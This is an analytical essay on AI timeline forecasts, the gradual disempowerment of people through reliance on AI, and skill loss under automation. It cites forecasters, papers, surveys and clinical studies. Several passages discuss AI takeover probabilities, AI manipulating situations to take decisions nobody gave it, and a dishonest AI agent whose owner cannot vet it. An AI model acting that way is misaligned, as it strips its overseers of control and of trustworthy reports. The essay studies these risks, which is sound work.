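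The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Its authors never claimed that the details were likely. Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he would have given perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop. The story's date was also earlier than the authors' median. When work began in early 2024, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but moving the plot by a year or two would have required extensive rewriting, and the whole team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other single year and still give most of the probability to the many years after it.

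In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model. It simulates AI research repeatedly, drawing different values for uncertain quantities such as how fast AI's research skill improves, and counts how often a milestone falls in each year. The main early milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. The medians were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for a Japanese technology site. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

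Such a model can represent the feedback between better AI and faster research, which a straight line leaves out, but it depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a dispute over one of them, how much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines had become slightly shorter and that better modelling and evidence had left it "somewhat more confident". At that time Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

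### The update of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The biggest single reason was METR's assessment, from which they too derived a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

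They began with several simple calculations:

- They extended the recent growth of AI's "research taste" in a straight line, which gives a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs.
- They extended the productivity gains that staff report, assuming exponential growth, and got mid-2028. Staff may exaggerate these gains, but growth may also be faster than exponential.
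- They extended Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated and got late 2027.
- They looked at how much additional research speed comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and at how fast that amount is growing. This gives December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI provided no meaningful speedup a year ago.
- They used a small model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year and therefore a SAR in 2027. It assumes that better software can sustain an explosion without more hardware.

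The dates agree fairly well, but the calculations are not independent. Anthropic's staff polls, its ratings of its own automation and METR's reading of its scores all rely on information from inside the company. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff are too optimistic, several of the dates could be wrong in the same direction.

Lifland and colleagues then returned to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. In those histories the median date for a SAR is February 2027, earlier than any of the simple calculations gave. In a typical one, AI already has about the research taste of a median human researcher, and further automation speeds up progress even more. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later, because the speedup grows more slowly in these histories than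 in most of those selected on the November speedup alone.

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but this surprise was very large. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, less than 4% of simulated histories reached a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November. The February date is based on those unusual histories, so it is only as good as the model's account of why they were unusual. If the speedup came from something the model leaves out, they may have the right speedup for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for explanations of the model's error, including changes to its structure, and reached no firm conclusion.

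The filter also relies on a rough estimate as if it were exact. At the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be only 1.24 times, and filtering on that figure would keep many slower histories.

### What individual forecasters expect

A single person can use evidence that no model includes, such as private information, but nobody else can check how they weighed it. Christiano gave the most widely reported estimate on 16 November. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development did not slow. He put the chance of an AI takeover within the year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions.

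He had changed his mind in the preceding two months because of METR's assessment and how well AI systems now do research in mathematics and computer science. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Ryan Greenblatt says he was "seriously wrong" about this year's speedup and that the assessment made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, already held a similar view before METR published. NDTV quoted him in October as saying superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, although he called AI's abilities "spiky"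 and thought it still lacked some common sense.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks they should have changed their minds months ago, because METR largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about themselves.

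Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, has moved in the same direction. In February, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he pressed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on why AI that does not learn on the job should be so close to human level. Amodei gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years and thought it might take only a few. By late November, Patel was saying he had explained why extreme superintelligence could come soon, though this is a change of emphasis more than a dated forecast.

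Others have changed their forecasts much less, though even Ege Erdil, a prominent sceptic and a researcher at Google DeepMind, has moved somewhat. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Kokotajlo on 27 November. Erdil put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within about three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. When Patel interviewed him in 2025 for *AGI is still 30 years away*, he expected 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible.

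Some sceptics dispute the evidence without offering a date. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were speaking for themselves. Between them, they objected that the redacted report lacks empirical rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Their finding matters for the dates because a company cannot keep increasing its spending this quickly for long, whereas a speedup that came from AI could lead to further speedups.

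### Why 2027 and 2050 are partly answers to different questions

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Futures Model | Dec 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% chance) |
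| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Aug 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | Oct 2032 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 Nov 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, to Patel | 16 Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year | Development does not slow |
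| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Erdil, to Patel | 27 Nov 2026 | Software-driven intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil, to Patel | 27 Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None stated |

Forecasts of a SAR in 2027 and AGI in 2050 can both be right. A SAR has to excel only at AI research, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including judging, therapy and teaching. One occupation that AI struggles to master could therefore delay AGI for years. Most of the panel must also agree that AGI exists.

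The condition that nobody slows down can also hide agreement between forecasters. Suppose someone gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if they do, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Their overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. That person agrees with the AI Futures Project's conditional forecast but thinks a SAR in 2027 is less likely than not. A slowdown is plausible. The Indian Express reports that Amodei called for all leading laboratories to slow down and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

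A large disagreement remains after these adjustments. TED-AI is fairly close to the institute's AGI, though it demands more skill and allows a few exceptions. Lifland and colleagues think TED-AI may well arrive before 2028, about 22 years before the panel's median. The panel answered before the mathematical results and METR's assessment, so some members would presumably give earlier dates now. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Even so, the panel would have to revise its forecast by a very large amount to close the gap.

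The clearest comparison is between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who discussed the same event on the same day with much the same evidence. They differ mainly over whether better AI can keep speeding up research when computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects this speedup to go a long way before it stalls, and remaining weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people, to disappear along the way. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give this view much credence.

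Patel remarks that the gap between them is not huge, and he is right when the question is whether society needs a plan. The gap looks bigger over a single year. Spread evenly over three years, Erdil's 10 to 20% comes to about 3.5 to 7% a year, and Christiano's one in three is roughly five to ten times as high. Erdil's figure covers only a software-driven explosion, so his chance of superintelligence by any route would be somewhat higher.

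### How well earlier forecasts have done

Many recent forecasting errors have been underestimates. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano told Patel that his most obvious mistake was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it did. Redwood Research had expected AI to handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as METR's, but the multiple now looks like 20. The November figure also surprised the AI Futures Project, which had a reputation for aggressive forecasts.

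Some forecasts were too early. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic, but it did not happen across the industry, and Mowshowitz calls the prediction "clearly wrong". Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company credit for making a prediction at all, but called the prediction imprecise and unlikely to come true.

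The predictions in *AI 2027* have had mixed results. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that nearly all of the scenario's predictions for the middle of that year had come true, about a month late, though these were the easiest to verify. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. Overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the speedup of AI research was only 17% of the prediction, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. AI companies' revenue was at 80% and has since passed the scenario's forecast.

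That 17% is hard to reconcile with November's conclusion that AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. The speedup may have gone from the scenario's least accurate prediction to ahead of schedule in less than a year. At least one of the two measurements may also be poor. Different people produced the February grade and METR's estimate, using different methods and data, and forecasters need to know the speedup more than any other quantity.

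In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in November 2026 it moved them much earlier. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to tell in advance which way the next revision will go, so such reversals don't show bad forecasting. The group's growing confidence in August is more worrying. It had added evidence and improved its model, yet even the model's most aggressive version gave only a remote chance of what METR found three months later. The February date now comes from a filtered version of the same model.

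### Many forecasters and one report

Many of the experts whose forecasts agreed in November had read the same document, METR's assessment. Treating each forecast as a separate reason to expect superintelligence soon therefore counts METR's evidence several times. Lifland's group, Christiano, Greenblatt and Shlegeris all reacted to the assessment, from which Anthropic had redacted most of the strongest evidence. Others then reacted to them. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that Christiano's interview added "further fuel" to a revision he had begun the week before.

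If METR is wrong, many of these forecasts are wrong too. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests one way it could be wrong. As Rodriguez explains, Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, Anthropic's scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason, only the part that wasn't redacted, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

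The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to undermine METR's result by comparing Anthropic with other companies using public data, but the comparison convinced him that the result was right. The mathematical results do not depend on METR, though they come from a field where AI is unusually strong. Anthropic stated in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because METR's estimate already relied on the company's internal data.

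The filtered model's median date for a SAR is February 2027. A spring without one would be weak evidence against the model, because half of the surviving histories reach that milestone later. A year without one would count heavily against the forecast for 2027, provided nobody had slowed down. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

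## How reliance on AI becomes hard to reverse

Companies and governments give work to AI once it performs well enough, and at first they can easily take the work back. Several writers argue that taking it back gets harder step by step, though nobody intends this. For example, an imaginary insurance company employs 1,000 people to settle claims for dented cars and flooded kitchens.

### From one delegated task to a closed department

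The insurer starts by letting AI settle small claims, because AI is cheaper and makes no more mistakes than staff do. Other employers use AI because they can't find workers. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) reports that the engineering company Siemens told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that industrial AI could ease manufacturing's labour shortage, citing more than 400,000 open jobs. Filling a vacancy with AI puts nobody out of work, but it leaves no former employee who could take the job back. The insurer might stop at this stage if the AI made expensive mistakes, or if the law required a person to approve every decision and that person had time to read the claims.

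Competitors then have to follow. If settling claims accounts for 10% of the insurer's prices and AI halves that cost, the insurer can charge 5% less, and rivals that keep their human staff lose customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two further advantages of AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow labour rules that have few equivalents for AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone, so an office could change how it makes decisions without dismissing anyone. A rule binding every competitor could halt this step, but the more money it costs them, the more reason they have to evade it. Countries without the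 rule may also grow faster.

The number of claims then grows beyond what people can check. Filing a claim now takes seconds, so customers file more, and the AI settles 50,000 a day. If one person can check 50 a day, checking them all would take 1,000 people, as many as the insurer employed at the start. The insurer therefore has ten people check a random sample of 500 a day. An error that affects one claim in 10,000 happens five times a day, but it appears in the sample only about once every 20 days. A second AI could check every claim, but the insurer would then rely on that AI too. A speed limit would help if it applied to everyone. Stock exchanges already do something similar when they halt trading after prices fall too fast.

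Next, the systems come to rely on one another. Garages let their AI negotiate repair costs with the insurer's AI, and banks pay out as soon as the two agree. If the insurer went back to human staff, its partners' systems would still be built to receive answers within seconds. The partners could keep a slower channel open for people, but each would have to pay for something hardly anyone used.

Finally, the insurer closes the old department. By then, little of it may be left, because companies stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, and young people stop learning it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A forecast can therefore weaken the human alternative even if the AI turns out worse than promised. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* lists what disappears along with the jobs, including apprenticeships, peer review and unwritten knowledge.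 A department that loses a tenth of its experienced staff each year and trains no replacements has fewer than half of them left after seven years. The insurer could pay some people to keep practising, but that would cost money every year and bring no benefit until the AI failed.

During the first three steps, the insurer could still return to its old methods, at some expense. It becomes dependent when its partners can no longer work with people, or when nobody is left who can do the job. Other companies can become dependent through a different sequence of steps. For example, a company that used AI to fill vacancies may never have had a human department to fall back on.

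### Dependence that feeds on itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process for a whole society. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is mainly about national security, and proposes that states threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous AI projects to deter any state from seizing AI dominance. It also describes three ways to lose control of AI. Someone might deliberately release a dangerous system, or automated AI research might outrun its safeguards. The third is gradual and requires neither an attack nor an accident.

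In this third scenario, AI starts with emails and office administration and goes on to run projects, departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage. Because AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. The paper calls this "self-reinforcing dependence". Each gain in efficiency makes the economy faster and more complex, so human managers are less able to run it and companies have another reason to replace them.

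Reliance on AI leads to what some call "irreversible entanglement", in which essential infrastructure and markets can no longer do without AI and people have lost the skills to take over. Governments are in the same position, because an army that removed its AI would be weaker than its rivals. People hand over authority through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money.

This account is about a page long and includes no measurements of how far the process has gone or how long it would take. Its least supported claim is that the process is irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which people cannot shut off without immense harm. But people still govern the grid. Engineers understand how it works, regulators oversee the companies that run it, and a government can have it rebuilt over twenty years. The comparison shows that stopping AI could become very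 harmful, but that alone would not put AI in charge. AI would also have to make decisions that people can no longer follow or redirect, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that business will become too fast and complex for human managers.

The paper also shows how strong the pressure to adopt AI is. It warns that armies could become unable to do without AI, yet it also calls AI-enabled weapons, and the careful use of AI in military command, increasingly essential. Its reasoning is that a state that refuses AI would be at the mercy of one that adopts it. If people who expect this dependence still recommend adoption, warnings alone are unlikely to stop others.

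### Institutions that no longer need people

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people will become unable to manage without AI. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that institutions will no longer need people. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people completely. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

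| System | What it needs from people now | What could change if AI provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and spending by consumers | Less money reaches people as wages, so their wishes shape production less |
| Culture | People who create, spread and adopt ideas | Ideas can spread even if they ruin the people who hold them |
| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers and willing compliance | Governments lose less by ignoring their citizens |

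In the US, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. People can buy what they want largely because they earn wages, so replacing their labour would also weaken their influence as customers. The paper includes a simplified graph, inspired by economic simulations, in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, the economy would seem to be booming during the period when people could most easily change course.

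Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could happen without absolute disempowerment, and ordinary measures of prosperity might not reveal it.

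The paper's argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed human followers. A belief that destroys the community holding it usually disappears too, which limits how harmful it can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems also created and spread ideas. Human culture could still flourish, but the paper compares this situation to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new ways to make and share their art but little influence over the states in which they live.

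The argument about the state has the best historical support. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff their police, and those people can refuse orders. "Rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income, depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated police might need its citizens even less. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. This suggests strong institutions can survive such income if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, and a fully automated state would not.

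Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems will correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their wages, but the paper argues that this would solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state, at a time when the state depends less on them. Influence between the systems can also work against people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Because the same incentives to replace people exist in all three systems, Kulveit and colleagues expect all three to weaken together. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they think intervention is still possible.

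Even if each AI system follows its instructions, competition between the institutions that use these systems could push human interests aside. This makes the argument harder to answer with better AI training, but also makes it depend on a broad claim about history. If institutions serve people mainly because of laws, habits and moral beliefs, losing the need for human labour would do less damage than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

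### When AI simply decides better

A simpler argument needs no theory of institutions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets it out in five steps:

1. AI becomes much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give AI most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI can often take further decisions that nobody gave it, because its skill lets it manipulate situations.
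4. If AI makes most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

Human control of a car, for example, may soon become a disadvantage, and therefore rare. AI might also take over tasks where its judgement is no better than a person's, because it is faster or cheaper.

The fourth step is the weakest. AI Impacts itself lists the main objection, which is that people already own software far superior to them at many tasks, and this does not generally disempower them. A driver who follows a navigation app at every turn still chooses the destination. Which decisions AI makes therefore matters more than how many it makes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left the wider judgement to people. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum is worth doing. AI might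 take over that judgement as well.

People could set AI's goals and still lose control if they could not tell whether it was pursuing those goals. AI Impacts quotes a 2023 comparison by Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to advise him. Interviews and references don't help much, because a dishonest candidate can do well in both. The child keeps full formal authority as the owner, but his actual control depends on whether he happened to hire someone honest.

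This argument and *Gradual Disempowerment* fail under different conditions. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the child's problem would largely disappear, but competition could still push people out of the economy. The child would still not know whom to trust even if institutions kept serving people's interests for other reasons.

### What 272 experts expected

Most of these arguments come from a small group of writers who already worry about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader panel of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

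One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Panelists rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

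Even if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk. The estimate was above 10% for only five risks. Loss of human agency was not one of them, so its estimate was between about 5 and 10%. It was also not among the five risks that the panel considered most severe without new precautions. Those five included "competitive dynamics", meaning a race to build and deploy AI, and the concentration of power among those who control it. The panel was therefore more worried about some of the forces that could produce dependence than about the loss of agency that might follow.

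The survey was poorly suited to measuring slow processes. Five years may be too short for an economy to stop needing people, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale makes security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change. "Overreliance and unsafe use", a related risk, ranked eighth when panelists chose their main concerns but only twentieth by severity, perhaps because the scale didn't capture what worried them. The survey's sample may also have raised the estimates, since people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The results suggest that experts thought a catastrophe of this kind was unlikely by 2030 but far from negligible, and they provide little evidence about later decades.

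### How far reliance has gone

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census question, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026). Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

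Neither figure measures dependence, because a survey of users counts a firm that uses AI to draft its newsletter, and could stop tomorrow, the same as a firm with a single AI system it cannot replace. Anthropic, for example, has Claude write most of its code but still employs engineers who know how to program, so it could continue without Claude, though much more slowly. A smaller company that had never hired programmers might use far less AI and still be unable to continue without it.

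Effects on earnings are also a poor measure of reliance. If every insurer uses AI to halve the cost of settling claims and passes the savings on to customers, none of them earns more, even though all may have closed their claims departments. Measures of activity, by contrast, can overstate reliance. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Losing AI might therefore affect those programmers less than their heavy use of it suggests.

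Hiring is a better clue to whether companies could go back to working without AI, because a company that stops recruiting beginners will eventually have no experts to fall back on. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. These findings would fit with companies keeping the people who know how to work without AI while hiring fewer successors. But hiring can also fall for other reasons, and some of the young people who weren't hired may have learned similar skills elsewhere.

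Measuring dependence directly would require asking firms how long they could operate without AI, when they last tried, and how many employees could do the work unaided. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Those figures would show how much influence AI has gained, but not whether a fallback exists. The adoption data therefore fit both a society that could still do without AI with moderate difficulty and one in which a few important systems are already irreplaceable.

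### Whether people would keep enough power to turn back

Several companies sell advanced AI, so customers who dislike one system can switch to another. This protects them from depending on a single supplier, but it does not reduce their dependence on AI, because every alternative is an AI system. Nor does it solve the problem in Cotra's story, where the child has plenty of candidates but no way to judge them. Competition could preserve human alternatives if enough customers were willing to pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect human artists, for example, to survive in niche markets. But an insurer whose human staff served 2% of customers could not suddenly take on the other 98%, although it could train people for the rest of the industry.

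A second source of protection is the law. People would still own the companies and elect the governments, and groups that do little paid work, such as pensioners, can have considerable political power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. On ownership, they cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. The example of pensioners is also limited, because they live in states that still need the cooperation of younger people.

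Legal power would still matter a great deal if people used it early enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. A parliament that notices the problem while experienced workers remain can order companies to retrain people. After those workers have gone, the same order would take years to have any effect. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would act in time, because companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That is a reason for concern, but industries with similar incentives have lost political fights before, including the tobacco companies that Kulveit and colleagues use as an example.

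*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped, institutions would still need people for the work that AI had not learned to do. But reliance could deepen in the work it had learned, since falling costs would allow more employers to use the same systems. The objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that people will lose their place in society as a whole than against the idea that particular industries will come to depend on AI.

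Adoption is also slow compared with forecasts of AI progress. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would take nearly five years to reach half, and many of those firms would still be able to stop. Slow adoption gives governments time to act and companies time to discover what AI does badly, but it can also make the loss of a fallback harder to notice. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI over twenty years, only as they retired, would never have to dismiss anyone, but it would end up with no one who had settled a claim by hand.

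## What studies show about skill loss and human supervision

An insurer that has replaced its last claims handler with an AI can still pay people to supervise the AI. But they may miss its mistakes or be unable to take over if it fails, because skills fade when people stop using them and people are bad at supervising a machine that almost always works. The wider decline of human skill and initiative through reliance on machines is called *enfeeblement*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it as a systemic risk, meaning one that can arise even if no single AI system misbehaves.

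### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and cockpits, describes how automation can weaken both operators' skills and their supervision of machines. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps the parts that were too difficult, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator no longer does the routine work that used to provide practice.

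An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like a beginner. When she has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to develop that feel. Bainbridge feared that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

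Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. Bainbridge calls it an "impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator.

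Her paper is an argument supported by a few older studies. It does not estimate how fast skills fade or how many failures supervisors miss, and only some newer studies have tried to measure such things with AI.

### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

The best-known study of professionals is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

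Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

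But the groups may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have worked faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

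When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Yet a review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Something other than lost skill, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

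The study is also an imperfect test of whether skills fade without use, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Three months of part-time assistance seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance. The cause matters if doctors are the fallback for AI, because those who had only stopped concentrating might recover within days of learning that the AI was gone, while those who had lost the skill would need retraining.

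### Learners who never acquire the skill

Someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The 52 participants programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

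According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore someone from the AI group about 70% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 26 people. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be between 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average.

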